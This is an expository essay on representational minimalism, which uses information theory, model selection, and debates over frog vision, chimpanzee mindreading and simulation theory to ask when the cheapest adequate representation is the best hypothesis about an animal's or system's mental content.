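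Real animals also differ from ideal decision-makers. Shtraukh-Adamsky and colleagues applied the best response rule for each task, unchanged, to the other two. Accuracy fell short of the best possible in all six cases, even with all four states kept separate. An animal that has to learn its responses might also learn more slowly with eight categories than with two. Slower learning would be a cost of the full code that Blackwell's theorem does not account for.

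### Putting a price on bits

Suppose the animal that meets eight kinds of object gains b from each item of food and loses at least b from each harmful meal, and each bit costs c per object. With no code, the animal should ignore everything, so it gains nothing. With the eat-or-ignore code, it eats a quarter of the objects it meets, all of them food, and gains 0.25b per object on average. The code is worth having if 0.25b is greater than 0.81c, so a bit must cost less than about 0.31b. The full code also yields 0.25b, because an object's shade never changes what the animal should do, but it costs 3c.

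If a bit costs a tenth as much as a meal is worth, so that c = 0.1b, the codes compare as follows.

| Code | Bits | Average payoff | Payoff minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Eat or ignore | 0.81 | 0.25b | 0.17b |
| Size only | 1 | 0 | −0.10b |
| Size and motion | 2 | 0.25b | 0.05b |
| Size, motion and shade | 3 | 0.25b | −0.05b |

The size-only code carries more bits than the eat-or-ignore code but provides no benefit, because half of the small objects are harmful. The full code is worse than having no code.

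These results assume that all eight kinds are equally likely, the tenth meal is worth as much as the first, the animal makes no mistakes, and it has no other use for size, motion or shade. An animal with more tasks might need the distinctions that this one can ignore. The results also assume that cost is proportional to the number of bits. The fly's light-sensitive cells do not fit that assumption, because they also use energy just to stay ready. If having any code adds a fixed cost f, the eat-or-ignore code is worth having only if 0.25b is greater than f + 0.81c.

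The cost of a representation also depends on what is counted. If cost depended on the number of categories instead of bits, the size-only code would cost the same as the eat-or-ignore code, because both have two categories. Shtraukh-Adamsky and colleagues tried four measures of cost: distinctions in the senses, the capacity to hold categories, the categories in use, and bits. In one of their examples, which counts bits, the code separates one state in four from the rest and raises accuracy from 50% to 75%. Its benefit equals its cost at about 0.308 units of payoff per bit, the same ratio as in the example with eight kinds, because both codes carry 0.81 bits and add a quarter of a unit of payoff. The costs per bit in these examples are hypothetical, and nobody has measured c for an animal.

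Choosing the code with the highest expected payoff minus a penalty c per bit is a standard problem in rate–distortion theory, the part of information theory that deals with imperfect copies. The rate is the number of bits, and the distortion is the average payoff lost to errors. R(D) is the smallest rate at which any code can achieve distortion D. The best code minimises D + cR(D).

The theory allows errors, so it includes codes that the table leaves out. Suppose the animal never eats anything harmful but notices only half of the food it meets. It then gains 0.125b per object. It eats one object in eight, so the entropy of its decisions is 0.54 bits, but 0.25 bits of that come from chance in whether it notices food. That leaves 0.29 bits of mutual information, so the code gives a net benefit if the encoding cost is below about 0.43b per bit. At an encoding cost of 0.35b per bit, the perfect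 eat-or-ignore code has a net loss of 0.03b per object and the unreliable one has a net gain of 0.02b, so an animal that misses food half the time is not necessarily badly designed.

### How cost grows with the world

Marzen and DeDeo used rate–distortion theory to ask whether an animal needs more bits as its world becomes more complicated. They assigned a random penalty to each way of mistaking one state of the world for another, then calculated the best codes for worlds with more and more states. The answer depended on how the animal's tolerance for error compared with the smallest penalty.

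An animal that tolerates more error than that can use a code of limited size however many states there are, because new states bring new synonyms, which are states it can treat alike with little harm. If the harm from confusing states follows one common distribution, an animal that tolerates 1% of the error it would make by guessing never needs more than 6.6 bits, and one that tolerates 0.1% never needs more than 10. Marzen and DeDeo compare this with a web search, where the number of keywords needed does not grow as the web does.

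Below the threshold, the animal has to separate even the states that are least harmful to confuse, and this gets harder with every new state. In a world with N states, an animal that tolerates half the harm of the least harmful mistake needs at least ½ log₂ N bits, which is four bits for 256 states and eight for 65,536.

Marzen and DeDeo predict that evolution will bring animals close to the threshold. As processing becomes more efficient, finer distinctions become worth their cost. But once an animal's tolerance for errors is below the threshold, accuracy costs more as its world becomes more complex, and it does better to accept more errors. Animals should therefore be only just able to make the subtlest distinctions that matter to them. Marzen and DeDeo assume that the costs of errors and processing are independent and add them together. The pressure to accept more errors remains if the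 processing cost is proportional to the number of symbols instead of bits. But they support the prediction with mathematics and simulation, not measurements of animals, and the threshold exists only if the cost of the least harmful mistake stays above zero as the world grows.

### Sweet spots

In *Representations are Rate-Distortion Sweet Spots*, Martínez uses the same theory to say what makes a signal a representation. A sweet spot is a point on the rate–distortion curve beyond which extra bits suddenly become much less useful. He proposes that a signal is a representation if the curve for its task has a sweet spot and the signal belongs to an encoding and decoding method that operates close to it.

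When the task is to report a coin toss, there is no sweet spot, because errors fall smoothly from 50% with no information to zero with one bit. Martínez then models a case closer to that of vervet monkeys, which have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. In the model, two kinds of animal are each present half the time, independently. Each kind has five properties, and four of them match the fifth with a probability of 95%.

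The ten properties can occur in 1,024 combinations, and recording them exactly would take about 4.3 bits on average. But the curve flattens sharply after two bits. Each of the first two bits removes 23 percentage points of error on average, and each bit after that removes less than two points. The best two-bit code uses one bit for each kind to record whether most of its five properties are present. The decoder then assumes that the kind has all five properties or none, which gets about 96% of the properties right.

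Sweet spots would make representational minimalism easier to apply, because investigators rarely know the encoding cost per bit. On a smooth curve, a small change in that cost slightly changes which code is best, but near a sharp bend, one code remains close to the best over a wide range of costs, so a rough estimate is enough. Martínez's two-bit code is also easy to interpret, since each bit indicates whether one kind of animal is present.

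Martínez's condition is stricter than the ordinary definition of a representation. The eat-or-ignore signal meets the ordinary definition but fails his condition. The animal's task, like the coin toss, depends on a single yes-or-no fact, so the curve has no sweet spot. Martínez accepts this kind of result because he thinks calling a response to a single cue a representation explains nothing.

The curve also depends on which errors count and how much. Martínez acknowledges that if theorists could choose the measure of error freely, any system would count as efficient by some measure. He therefore ties the measure to biological function or to some other history of reinforcement, which makes his account a version of teleosemantics. For the same reason, an investigator cannot infer an animal's task from a sweet spot without independent evidence about the task.

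### Simple in whose terms?

In *The Search for Simplicity*, Chater (1999) proposed that minds themselves use description length. Any finite set of observations fits infinitely many patterns. A row of alternating black and white squares might continue to alternate, or it might turn black forever just past the visible part. People expect it to alternate, and Chater argued that they choose whichever pattern gives the shortest encoding of what they have observed. This rules out the pattern "anything goes", which is simple but doesn't shorten the description of the squares. Chater thought the same principle could help explain perception, learning, memory and reasoning.

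He measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces the data. That length depends on the programming language, but the invariance theorem limits how much. For any two general-purpose languages, the lengths of the shortest programs for an object differ by at most a constant C, which is the same for every object. This is because one can write an emulator in the first language that runs programs written in the second. C is roughly the length of the emulator.

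The theorem may not settle which of two representations is simpler if their description lengths differ by much less than C. Suppose that the shortest descriptions of two candidates are 20 and 25 bits long in one language, and that C is 1,000 bits. Under the theorem, the second candidate could still have the shorter description in another language. Endress compares a language that has built-in addition and multiplication with one that has only addition. A program that multiplies is as short as one that adds in the first language but longer in the second, where the programmer has to build multiplication out of addition. To work out which of two tasks is simpler for an animal, researchers need a list of its primitives, the operations built into its nervous system.

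Chater warned that the constant may be very large and that the choice of language may matter for particular theories. He added that in some psychological cases, quite different languages had given surprisingly similar rankings of patterns. His principle can therefore work where the plausible languages give similar rankings, but only psychological evidence can show where they do.

Endress argues that formal simplicity is generally a poor guide to what people find easy. People find long division hard, though it is easy for computers, but they can mentally rotate solid objects, which would take a computer considerable processing power. Symmetry is easier to see than a repeated shape, although producing a mirror image means flipping the shape as well as copying and moving it. Animals readily learn to associate a taste with sickness, or a sound with pain, but find it hard or impossible to associate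 a taste with pain, even though each association is formally a link between two things.

His strongest examples hold the pattern constant and change what it applies to. Seven-month-old babies who had heard made-up words such as "ledidi" and "wijeje" treated "bapopo" as more familiar than "babapo", because it has the same pattern of repetition. Adults learned such patterns from vowels but not from consonants. Rats learned both equally well, so it is unlikely that adults did better with vowels just because vowels are much easier to hear. Adults also failed to notice the pattern in sequences such as noun, noun, verb, though they could learn it for categories such as animals and clothes. These differences should not exist if a pattern's formal complexity determined how easy it was to learn.

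People do sometimes prefer simple explanations. In one study, participants overwhelmingly preferred to explain a space alien's two symptoms by one disease instead of two. Endress suggests that a single cause may be easier to hold in working memory. Chater's principle would also explain the preference, and this experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations. The experiments on repetition are better evidence against a general principle of formal simplicity, but they measured learning, not energy, so they do not show that patterns that are hard to learn also take more energy to use.

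An investigator using representational minimalism has to count cost in the system's own primitives. "Small" is formally simpler than "small and moving". But if an animal's eye already has cells that respond only to small moving things, "small and moving" is a single primitive for that animal, and representing "small" would take extra circuitry for small things that keep still. Counting the words in each description would therefore rank the two costs in the wrong order.

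Endress notes that researchers can also infer the primitives from what an animal finds easy. This is reasonable, but if they infer the primitives from one task, they cannot then cite the animal's ease at that task as evidence that its representation has a low encoding cost. They need separate evidence for the primitives, such as the anatomy of the eye or the animal's performance on other tasks.

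## How does low cost support a hypothesis about content?

An investigator first lists the contents that would explain the behaviour and estimates the encoding cost of each for the particular system. The investigator then checks whether selection or training could have found the one with the lowest cost. If so, the investigator adopts it as a first hypothesis and looks for evidence against it, because ranking representations by cost does not by itself show which one a system has.

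An "obstacle ahead" signal and a map would both explain how the robot crosses a room without touching the walls. The map costs more if the robot has to build one from nothing. But if the robot already keeps a map to find its charger, using that map to avoid walls may cost less than adding an obstacle detector. The relevant cost is therefore the extra cost, given what the system already has. And if the robot has no sensor that works at a distance, training could not give it a signal that warns of a wall before it hits one.

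A system may not use a content that takes few resources to encode, even when that content is available and would be enough. Fitzpatrick (2015), in *Nativism, Empiricism, and Ockham's Razor*, warns against a similar shortcut in debates about innate knowledge. Even if a songbird's chicks hear enough of their species' song to learn it, the song might still be innate. To find out, one could raise chicks without letting them hear the song and see whether they sing it anyway.

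Encoding cost can give the investigator a reason to deny that the robot has a map, rather than just say nothing about it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes a "razor of silence" from a "razor of denial". If "obstacle ahead" explains everything the robot has done, the investigator has no reason to claim that it has a map, so silence is justified. Denial needs a further reason, because the robot could have a map that hasn't affected anything it has done so far. The further reason is that a useless map would take up memory and computation, so selection or training that saves resources would tend to remove it.

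### A worked example with odds

Bayes's theorem shows how much the investigator should change her mind when new evidence arrives. Roche and Sober, in *Hypotheses that Attribute False Beliefs*, give it in a form that uses odds:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the result under one hypothesis ÷ probability under the other)

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the investigator starts with odds of 4 to 1 for "obstacle ahead" over a map, a probability of 0.8. She blocks the robot's usual way out, and it goes straight to another exit that its sensors could not detect from where it started. A robot with only an obstacle signal would do this by luck with a probability of 0.05, and a robot with a map would do it with a probability of 0.8. The new odds are 4 × (0.05 ÷ 0.8) = 0.25, or 1 to 4, so the map now has a probability of 0.8.

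If the robot had failed to go straight to the other exit, the odds for "obstacle ahead" would have risen to 4 × (0.95 ÷ 0.2), or 19 to 1. The robot's earlier success in avoiding walls does not change the odds, because it is equally probable under both hypotheses. In this example, cost affects only the starting odds.

Starting odds of 4 to 1 in favor of "obstacle ahead" over a map depend on assumptions about the robot's training. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the obstacle signal arose during training and, if it did, a 90% chance that training selected it over a map. The probability of "obstacle ahead" is then 81%, or slightly better than 4 to 1. If there was only a 50% chance that the signal arose, the probability falls to 45%, and the map is the better first hypothesis despite its higher encoding cost.

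This calculation assumes that the robot has one representation or the other. If it does something very improbable under both, such as stopping to wait for the investigator to clear the way, she should suspect that her list is missing a candidate. Repeating the test in the same room also provides less evidence than it seems to, because the robot may be following a draught from the other exit, and ten more successes would not rule that out.

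### What overturns the cheap hypothesis

Two contents that fit equally well where a system evolved or trained can lead to different predictions elsewhere, as they did when the investigator blocked the robot's route. Testing the system in new conditions is therefore often the easiest way to overturn a hypothesis supported by low encoding cost. These tests work best when the investigator writes down in advance what each content predicts, because it is too easy to stretch "obstacle ahead" afterward to cover whatever happens.

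The state that makes the robot turn may also help it estimate how far it is from its charger. If so, the content "obstacle ahead" is too limited to explain both uses. Additional uses also change the comparison of encoding costs. A map that serves six tasks may have a lower encoding cost than six separate signals combined, even if its cost is higher than that of any one signal.

Inherited machinery also weakens the hypothesis. An animal may have a rich representation because its ancestors needed it, or because adapting an existing one took few extra resources. Both possibilities lower the starting odds that the animal represents the content that takes the fewest resources to encode, though neither rules it out. Researchers can use anatomy and comparisons with related species to judge how likely each possibility is.

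The most direct evidence about content comes from changing the vehicle and observing the effect. When Wijmans and colleagues copied one blind agent's memory into another, the second agent took a shorter route. A record of collisions alone could not explain this. Researchers use similar interventions on other neural networks. An intervention can mislead if it puts the system into a state it would never enter by itself.

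### Morgan's canon

Psychologists have long used a similar rule, known as Morgan's canon, to interpret animal behavior. In 1894 C. Lloyd Morgan wrote that nobody should explain an action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one could account for it. The canon ranks faculties from lower to higher, not by the resources they require. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Morgan's Canon* notes that psychologists were linking it to parsimony by the early twentieth century, although Morgan warned that a true explanation need not be simple.

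In *Parsimony and Models of Animal Minds*, Sober asks what could justify Morgan's canon. He uses a modern version, on which we should prefer explanations that attribute lower orders of intentionality. A dog that believes there is a bone in the yard has a first-order state. If it believes that its owner sees it digging, it has a second-order state, because the belief is about another mind.

If any animal with second-order states also has first-order ones, then a dog is at least as likely to have first-order states as second-order ones. This remains true whatever the dog does, so it cannot be what Morgan meant, because he allowed that evidence could justify attributing a higher faculty.

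Anyone applying the canon has to compare hypotheses that exclude each other, such as "first-order states only" and "second-order states too". Probability theory alone does not determine which of these is more probable, just as it does not determine whether a basket is more likely to hold exactly one apple or exactly two. According to Sober, choosing between them requires evidence, such as a survey of how many species have each kind of state, or a well-supported theory. Morgan thought that Darwin's theory supported the canon. Sober rejected Morgan's argument in that essay, but Clatterbuck and Sober now defend it in *Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon* (2025).

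In other work, Sober argues that appeals to parsimony often stand in for assumptions about a particular subject. For example, biologists who call group selection unparsimonious may really mean that the conditions for it are demanding and rare. Fitzpatrick applies the same idea to innate knowledge. Researchers often say that a theory is simpler if it posits less innate structure. But if simplicity is measured by counting the adjustable connections in a neural network, the simplest theory is that every connection is innate, because that leaves nothing to adjust. Fitzpatrick thinks the preference for less innate structure makes most sense as a claim about biology, since the genome can carry only so much information and evolution has had only so much time.

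Representational minimalism assumes that a surplus representation has a cost and that selection or training would have acted on that cost. If either assumption is false, a content's low encoding cost is no reason to believe that the system represents it.

### When parsimony helps prediction

Sober also describes a justification for parsimony that makes no assumption about what the animal's brain can afford. A model with many adjustable parameters can fit the data it already has very closely and still predict new data badly, because it has fitted the accidents of the sample. The statistician Hirotugu Akaike found a way to correct for this. His criterion, AIC, gives each model a score:

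log(probability of the data under the best-fitting version of the model) − k

The logarithm is natural and k is the number of adjustable parameters. Under fairly general assumptions, the score is an unbiased estimate of how well the model will predict new data.

One use of AIC is to ask whether chimpanzees care about each other. Sober discusses an experiment by Silk and colleagues in which chimpanzees could send food both to their own cage and to another. They did not do this significantly more often when the other cage held a chimpanzee. To show how AIC would work on such a question, Sober invented data in which a chimpanzee feeds both animals in 49% of cases, only itself in 46%, only the other in 3%, and neither in 2%.

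A selfish model, in which the other chimpanzee makes no difference, predicts 47.5%, 47.5%, 2.5% and 2.5%. A model with two more parameters, which allow the other's benefit to matter, fits the percentages exactly. If the percentages come from 100 choices, the better fit raises the score by about 0.15 and the extra parameters lower it by 2, so the selfish model scores higher. If they come from 10,000 choices, the better fit raises the score by about 14.8 and the extra parameters still lower it by 2, so the more complex model scores higher by nearly 13.

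With AIC, unlike Morgan's canon, an investigator can calculate how much better a complex model must fit to be worth using. But Sober points out that a model known to be false can score better than one known to be true. With 100 choices, the selfish model's higher score is a reason to use it for prediction, not to conclude that chimpanzees are indifferent to each other. AIC also counts the parameters in a scientist's model, which need not correspond to anything the chimpanzee's brain has to build.

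### What the frog's eye detects

A frog shoots out its tongue at small, dark things that move past its eyes, and it usually catches a fly. Philosophers disagree about what the visual state that triggers the tongue represents. Ruth Millikan holds that it represents frog food. On her theory, a state's content depends on the mechanisms that use it and on what had to be true for those mechanisms to benefit the animal's ancestors. Snapping at a small, dark thing fed the frog's ancestors only when the thing was food.

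Karen Neander holds that the frog's perceptual state represents something small, dark and moving. On her theory, a perceptual state represents whatever selection favoured the visual system for responding to. Selection cannot have favoured a frog's eyes for detecting nutrients, because they cannot do that. Neander also wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that sets out both positions.

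On Millikan's reading, a frog that swallows an airgun pellet has made a mistake. On Neander's reading, it correctly saw that something small and dark was moving, and was merely unlucky. Her reading still allows for error, as when frogs with certain kinds of brain damage try to catch an experimenter's hand or even their own limbs, which are not small moving prey on anyone's account.

Counting bits can't settle this disagreement. Suppose that one in ten of the things a frog sees is small, dark and moving, and that in its pond exactly those things are food. A signal for "small, dark and moving" and a signal for "food" would then carry the same 0.47 bits on average, because they would be on at the same times. If one in ten of the small, dark, moving things were not food, the signal would carry 0.47 bits about appearance and 0.39 bits about food, but the frog would still have one signal with one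 encoding cost. Millikan also doesn't require the signal to have matched food perfectly, only well enough to explain why frogs benefited.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that selection cannot separate such contents either. If snapping at flies was good for frogs, and flies were the only small, dark, moving things around, then snapping at small, dark, moving things was equally good for them. The usual reply is that selection favours a trait only for effects that contributed to its success, so the heart's function is to pump blood, not to make a thumping sound. This reply does not help with the frog because both properties contributed, since the fly's appearance triggered the snap and its nutrients fed the frog.

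A test with pellets wouldn't help either. Millikan and Neander agree about which circuit the frog has, so they also agree that it will snap at a pellet. Every result has the same probability on both readings, so no result changes the odds between them.

Computational cost seems more promising. Detecting that something is small, dark and moving takes much less circuitry than working out whether it is nutritious, which might require the frog to tell species apart or use another sense. If the choice were between these two circuits, representational minimalism would favour "small, dark and moving". But Millikan does not claim that the frog has the additional circuitry. She holds that the simpler circuit already represents food. The difference in computational cost counts against her view only if we also assume that a perceptual state represents the property its circuit detects, regardless of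 the benefit of detecting it.

### Does a state mean what its circuit detects?

A story by Paul Pietroski supports this premise. Animals called kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that red things cause. These kimu enjoy the state, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to see the sunrise or red flowers. Predators called snorfs hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only because the climbers avoid the snorfs. On Millikan's theory, the state represents the absence of snorfs. Pietroski finds this implausible, since a kimu might never have seen a snorf and would eagerly join a crowd of snorfs if someone planted a red flag among them.

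Millikan accepts that her theory has this consequence. She argues that nobody can see that something is nutritious, so if states could represent only what causes them, a tortoise could never represent that there is food ahead. Carolyn Price defends her by arguing that avoiding snorfs is a better reason to climb a hill than wanting to see something red. The flag shows that red controls the state, which Millikan never denied. The story therefore supports the premise only for readers who already think that what controls a state matters more than why it was useful.

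Vision science gives the premise better support. Its standard explanations start with visible features such as size and motion, and only later bring in properties that the eye cannot detect. Neander argues that if the frog's state represented only food, the earlier stage would have no place in the explanation. This is a good reason to accept the premise for early vision, but it doesn't show that the premise is true of every representation.

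Applied strictly, the premise also leads to implausible contents. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that guide them down to the oxygen-free sediment where they can live. If the magnets' state represents what it responds to, it represents the direction of the local magnetic field. Someone could then hold a bar magnet above the bacteria and lead them up to their deaths, and the bacteria would not have misrepresented anything. Similarly, the frog's state responds to a pattern of light on its retina, so perhaps it represents that pattern and not the thing in front of the frog.

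Low computational cost makes this problem worse, because detecting a pattern on the retina takes less computation than detecting an object at a distance. Neander avoids the problem with an additional condition. Selection favoured responding to the retinal pattern as a means of responding to the object, and not the other way round, so the object is the content even though detecting it takes more computation. Thoughts about tomorrow are a further exception, since tomorrow cannot have caused them. The premise is plausible for simple perception once Neander's condition is added, but cost alone gives an investigator who rejects her theory no reason to choose "small, dark and moving" over "food".

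### Contents that make the frog wrong

Roche and Sober explicitly assume that a neural state means whatever raises its probability when other causes stay the same. They don't claim that this is an adequate theory of meaning, but it lets them use AIC to compare hypotheses about content. Researchers would present a frog with flies, pellets, both and neither, and record how often the state occurs. The hypothesis that the state means "fly" scores better if the state occurs much more often for flies than for pellets, while "small dark object" scores better if it occurs equally often for both. Data from a frog that has seen only flies can't be used to choose between the two hypotheses.

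Roche and Sober also compare "fly" with patterns on the retina. Suppose ten patterns can each trigger the state, each to a different degree. A model based on the patterns needs ten parameters and gives the data a probability of 0.9. A model based on flies needs one parameter and gives the data a probability of 0.1. The scores are −10.1 for the patterns and −3.3 for flies, so "fly" predicts better. But if all ten patterns raised the probability of the state by the same amount, the retinal model would need only one parameter and would score −1.1. Roche and Sober think that different patterns often do have significantly different effects. The frog has the same retina in either case, so we can't infer its encoding costs from these scores.

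It is a mistake to prefer a hypothesis about content just because it is charitable to the animal, treating it as always right rather than often wrong. Roche and Sober show why by comparing a frog that has one category for flies and pellets with a frog that has a separate category for each but sometimes confuses them. The first frog is never wrong and needs fewer categories, but it eats every pellet it meets.

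In one example, a frog gains 2 units by eating a fly and loses 80 by eating a pellet. It meets a fly one time in eight and a pellet five times in eight. A discriminating frog that confuses flies and pellets half the time does better than a frog that doesn't discriminate and eats both, by about 24.9 units per encounter. Even if it confuses them 99% of the time, it does better by 0.25 units, because it leaves a few pellets uneaten. The finer categories are worth having as long as their extra encoding cost is less than this gain.

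This result depends on what the undiscriminating frog does. If it refused both flies and pellets, it would lose nothing, and with these payoffs the discriminating frog would do better only if it made errors less than 0.5% of the time. Roche and Sober acknowledge that this changes the condition. They are still right that a fitter animal can have more false beliefs, so an investigator should not reject a content just because it would sometimes make the animal wrong.

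### Do chimpanzees read minds or behaviour?

The richer hypothesis about chimpanzees may have the lower encoding cost. In experiments by Melis and colleagues, described by the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, a person took food away whenever they saw or heard a chimpanzee reaching for it. The chimpanzees adapted by reaching in ways the person could not detect. One explanation is that they represented what the person could see, which would make them mindreaders, animals that attribute mental states to others. Another is that they had learned how people behave when facing certain directions, and did not represent seeing.

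Povinelli and Vonk (2003) argued in *Chimpanzee minds* that attributing mindreading to chimpanzees adds no explanatory power and makes explanations no more economical. A chimpanzee can find out what someone sees only from how they behave and where they are, so every mindreading explanation has an alternative that uses just those cues. Povinelli and Vonk (2004) added in *We don't need a microscope to explore the chimpanzee's mind* that a mindreading system would depend on a system for representing behaviour. If mindreading is an addition to a system the animal needs anyway, the mindreading hypothesis seems to have the higher cost.

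But the addition may replace many separate rules, as a single state did for the animal facing traffic. A chimpanzee might have six cues to whether a rival can see some food, such as the direction of the rival's head, and five possible responses, such as waiting. Linking each cue directly to each response would take 30 rules. With one state for "the rival can see it", the chimpanzee would need only 11 links, six from the cues to the state and five from the state to the responses.

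Defenders of mindreading, such as Michael Tomasello and Josep Call, make a similar point about theories. Sceptics can explain each experiment with its own behavioural rule, whereas mindreading explains all the experiments at once. Andrews (2016), in *Snipping or Editing?*, likewise contrasts the many behaviours that mindreading unifies with the single intermediate variable that sceptics would remove. But a theory that unifies experiments does not necessarily require the chimpanzee to encode less. The count of 11 against 30 supports mindreading only if the animal would have needed most of the behavioural rules.

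Researchers can test whether an intermediate state exists. Sober's *Ockham's Razor and Chimpanzee Mind-Reading* compares causal models with and without such a state. Researchers cannot distinguish the models using one cue and one response, but they might be able to using two responses to the same cue. Suppose that when a rival faces the food, the state comes on 80% of the time. When it is on, a chimpanzee has a 90% chance of waiting and, independently, a 90% chance of keeping quiet. When it is off, each chance is 10%. Overall, each response occurs 74% of the time, and the two occur together 65% of the time. If two unconnected rules produced the responses at the same rates, they would occur together only 55% of the time. These figures are invented, and in a real experiment hunger or alarm could also link the responses.

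Even a convincing result would not show that the state represents seeing. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that, in general, evidence for a common cause is not yet evidence about what kind of cause it is. The state could represent a geometric fact, that the line between the rival's eyes and the food is unobstructed, with the same links and the same cost. The chimpanzee case is then like the frog's, except that an experiment could distinguish the two contents. Researchers could let a chimpanzee look through a screen that seems solid from the outside, then see what it does when a rival is behind the screen. A mindreader could use its own experience to work out that the rival can see. An animal that relied on whether barriers look solid would not reach that conclusion unless it had learned a new rule about that screen.

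The dispute is hard to end because sceptics can add another behavioural rule after every result. Halina (2015), in *Inference and Error in Comparative Psychology*, replies that the experiments have severely tested mindreading but not the behaviour-reading alternatives. Chimpanzees could have failed the tests, which would have been evidence against mindreading, whereas a rule devised afterwards to fit the results was never at risk of being refuted by them. This is a good reason to give mindreading more credit than the sceptics do, though a behavioural rule that predicted new results would deserve the same credit.

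Hayley Clatterbuck thinks that Sober's use of model selection does not answer the sceptics' argument. In *Chimpanzee Mindreading and the Value of Parsimonious Mental Models* (2015), she instead applies model selection to the models that chimpanzees themselves use to predict behaviour, and argues that models that include mental states would give them an adaptive advantage. Parsimony then matters because it is useful to the animal, as representational minimalism requires. If she is right, selection would favour mindreading, but this does not show that chimpanzees evolved it.

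### How people predict decisions

Cost is easier to apply to human mindreading, because the rival theories propose different mechanisms. Both accept that people predict others' decisions from their beliefs and desires. On one theory, the brain has a separate system for making these predictions, with its own information about how minds work. On the simulation theory, people use the system that makes their own decisions and feed it the other person's beliefs and desires.

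In *Simulation, simplicity, and selection* (2009), Schulz argues that natural selection favours simulation. A separate system would need its own store of knowledge, extra energy, and connections to the rest of the brain. Since people already have a system that turns beliefs and desires into decisions, selection would tend not to produce another one to do the same job.

Schulz recognises that a second system could be worth its cost. It might let people make their own decisions while predicting someone else's, or serve as a backup, like the extra landmarks a food-storing bird memorises. He concludes that neither benefit applies here. People usually must predict what someone will do before deciding how to respond, so doing both at once would save little time. He also cites indirect evidence that predicting others' decisions and making one's own interfere with each other, as one would expect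 if both used the same system.

The interference is weak evidence, because two separate systems could also interfere with each other if both needed the same attention or working memory. Simulation may also save less than it seems to. To simulate a rival who wants to steal her food, a person has to keep the rival's desires separate from her own and avoid acting on the resulting decision. Whatever does this is also extra machinery and should be counted in the comparison.

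## Why does the cheapest representation depend on the environment?

No single ranking of contents by encoding cost, such as one with "obstacle ahead" near the bottom and maps near the top, is right for every system. An investigator therefore can't rely on a fixed ranking to choose between two hypotheses that explain the same behaviour. Two contents can swap places when a system gains a task, when something it often met becomes rare, or when food runs short. The ranking depends on at least four features of the ecology: what stays constant, which tasks share a representation, how often each case arises, and how scarce energy is.

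### What stays constant

In *Thought without Representation* (1986), the philosopher John Perry imagined the Z-landers, who live in a small place, never leave it and never hear from anyone elsewhere. When a Z-lander sees rain, she says "It is raining", and the others fetch their umbrellas. The truth of her report depends only on the weather in Z-land, but Perry argued that no part of her words or thoughts has to stand for Z-land. Every weather report she hears is about the place where she already is, so keeping a record of the place would not change what she does.

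Recording the place would add no bits, because a variable with only one value has zero entropy. But it would require more complex syntax. "Raining" would have to become a relation between the weather and a place, and some state would have to fill the extra argument slot with the same entry every time.

Suppose the Z-landers start travelling to the next valley and receiving forecasts for both. Rain there is no reason to take an umbrella to the fields at home, so a Z-lander now has to remember which valley each forecast concerns. This adds about 0.47 bits per forecast if one forecast in ten is for the next valley, and one bit if the two valleys come up equally often. The syntactic cost rises in a single step instead of gradually, because a Z-lander needs the extra argument place as soon as the second valley matters at all.

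For a Z-lander who stays at home, the shortest adequate content is "it is raining", and for one who travels it is "it is raining in Z-land". A visitor might well attribute the longer content to both, because her own thoughts about the weather need it. Nothing the Z-landers do at home would show that she was wrong. To find out, she would have to watch one of them hear a forecast of rain and then walk over the hill for the first time. If the walker still expects rain on the other side, the walker's state probably leaves out the place.

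Wijmans and colleagues trained a blind agent in a single house, so it likewise never had to represent which house it was in.

### Which tasks share a representation

The animal that meets eight equally likely kinds of object needs only 0.81 bits to separate food, which is small and moving, from everything else. If large moving objects are predators, the animal must distinguish the quarter of objects it should eat, the quarter it should flee and the half it can ignore. The smallest adequate code then carries (1/4 × 2) + (1/4 × 2) + (1/2 × 1) = 1.5 bits.

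Shade still makes no difference. But suppose the animal also changes colour to match whatever it is next to, so that shade matters for every object. Each of the three groups then splits into a light half and a dark half, which adds one bit and brings the total to 2.5 bits. The animal now needs every distinction except the one between large and small objects that keep still. If it also hides behind the large ones, it needs that distinction too.

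| Tasks | Groups to keep apart | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Eat | 2 | 0.81 |
| Eat, flee | 3 | 1.5 |
| Eat, flee, hide | 4 | 2 |
| Eat, flee, match shade | 6 | 2.5 |
| Eat, flee, hide, match shade | 8 | 3 |

An animal that eats, flees and hides could have a separate yes-or-no signal for each task, each carrying 0.81 bits, for a total of 2.43. Or it could represent size and motion, at one bit each, and work out what to do from those. The three signals take more bits because they partly repeat one another. If an object is food, for example, it is not a predator or a hiding place. So this animal needs fewer bits to represent size and motion than to represent what to do, whereas the animal whose only task was eating needed more.

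The first hypothesis about content also changes, from something like "food here" for the animal that only eats to "small" and "moving" for the animal with three tasks. It would be odd to say that a signal for "small" means food when the same signal helps the animal decide whether to flee. The count leaves out the work of combining size and motion for each task. If that took a lot of circuitry, or if the eye already had a cell for each of the three groups, separate signals might still take fewer resources.

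### How often each case arises

Suppose that small moving objects become rare, so that food makes up 1 in 100 of the objects the animal meets instead of 1 in 4. If a meal is worth b, the benefit of recognising food falls 25-fold, from 0.25b to 0.01b per object. The number of bits the code carries falls only tenfold, from about 0.81 to 0.08, because the answer is now almost always "ignore". The highest cost per bit at which the code is still worthwhile therefore falls from about 0.31b to 0.12b.

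At a cost of 0.1b per bit, the eat-or-ignore code is still just worth having, but if food becomes rarer than about 1 in 380 objects, the animal does better without it. This calculation favors rare categories because it assumes that a signal that is seldom on costs little. If the circuit also uses 0.05b per object to stay ready, the code is worth having when 1 in 4 objects is food, but not when 1 in 100 is, even if the bits cost nothing.

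Rare cases can still be worth representing if enough depends on them. Suppose a meal is worth b to an animal, 1 object in 100 is a predator, and failing to recognise a predator does 50b of harm. A signal that detects predators is then worth up to about 6b per bit. The value of representing a distinction depends on how often it changes the right action, multiplied by how much the right action is then worth.

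An animal that has room for only a few categories should use most of them for frequent or important tasks. In the 2026 preprint *Between Interface and Truth*, Dalla Riva gives the example of a bird of prey that distinguishes movements finely but the textures of still things only coarsely. The preprint's simulations support this prediction only weakly. As tasks that depended on one part of the world gained weight, that part tended to gain categories, but the effect was small and the error bars mostly overlapped.

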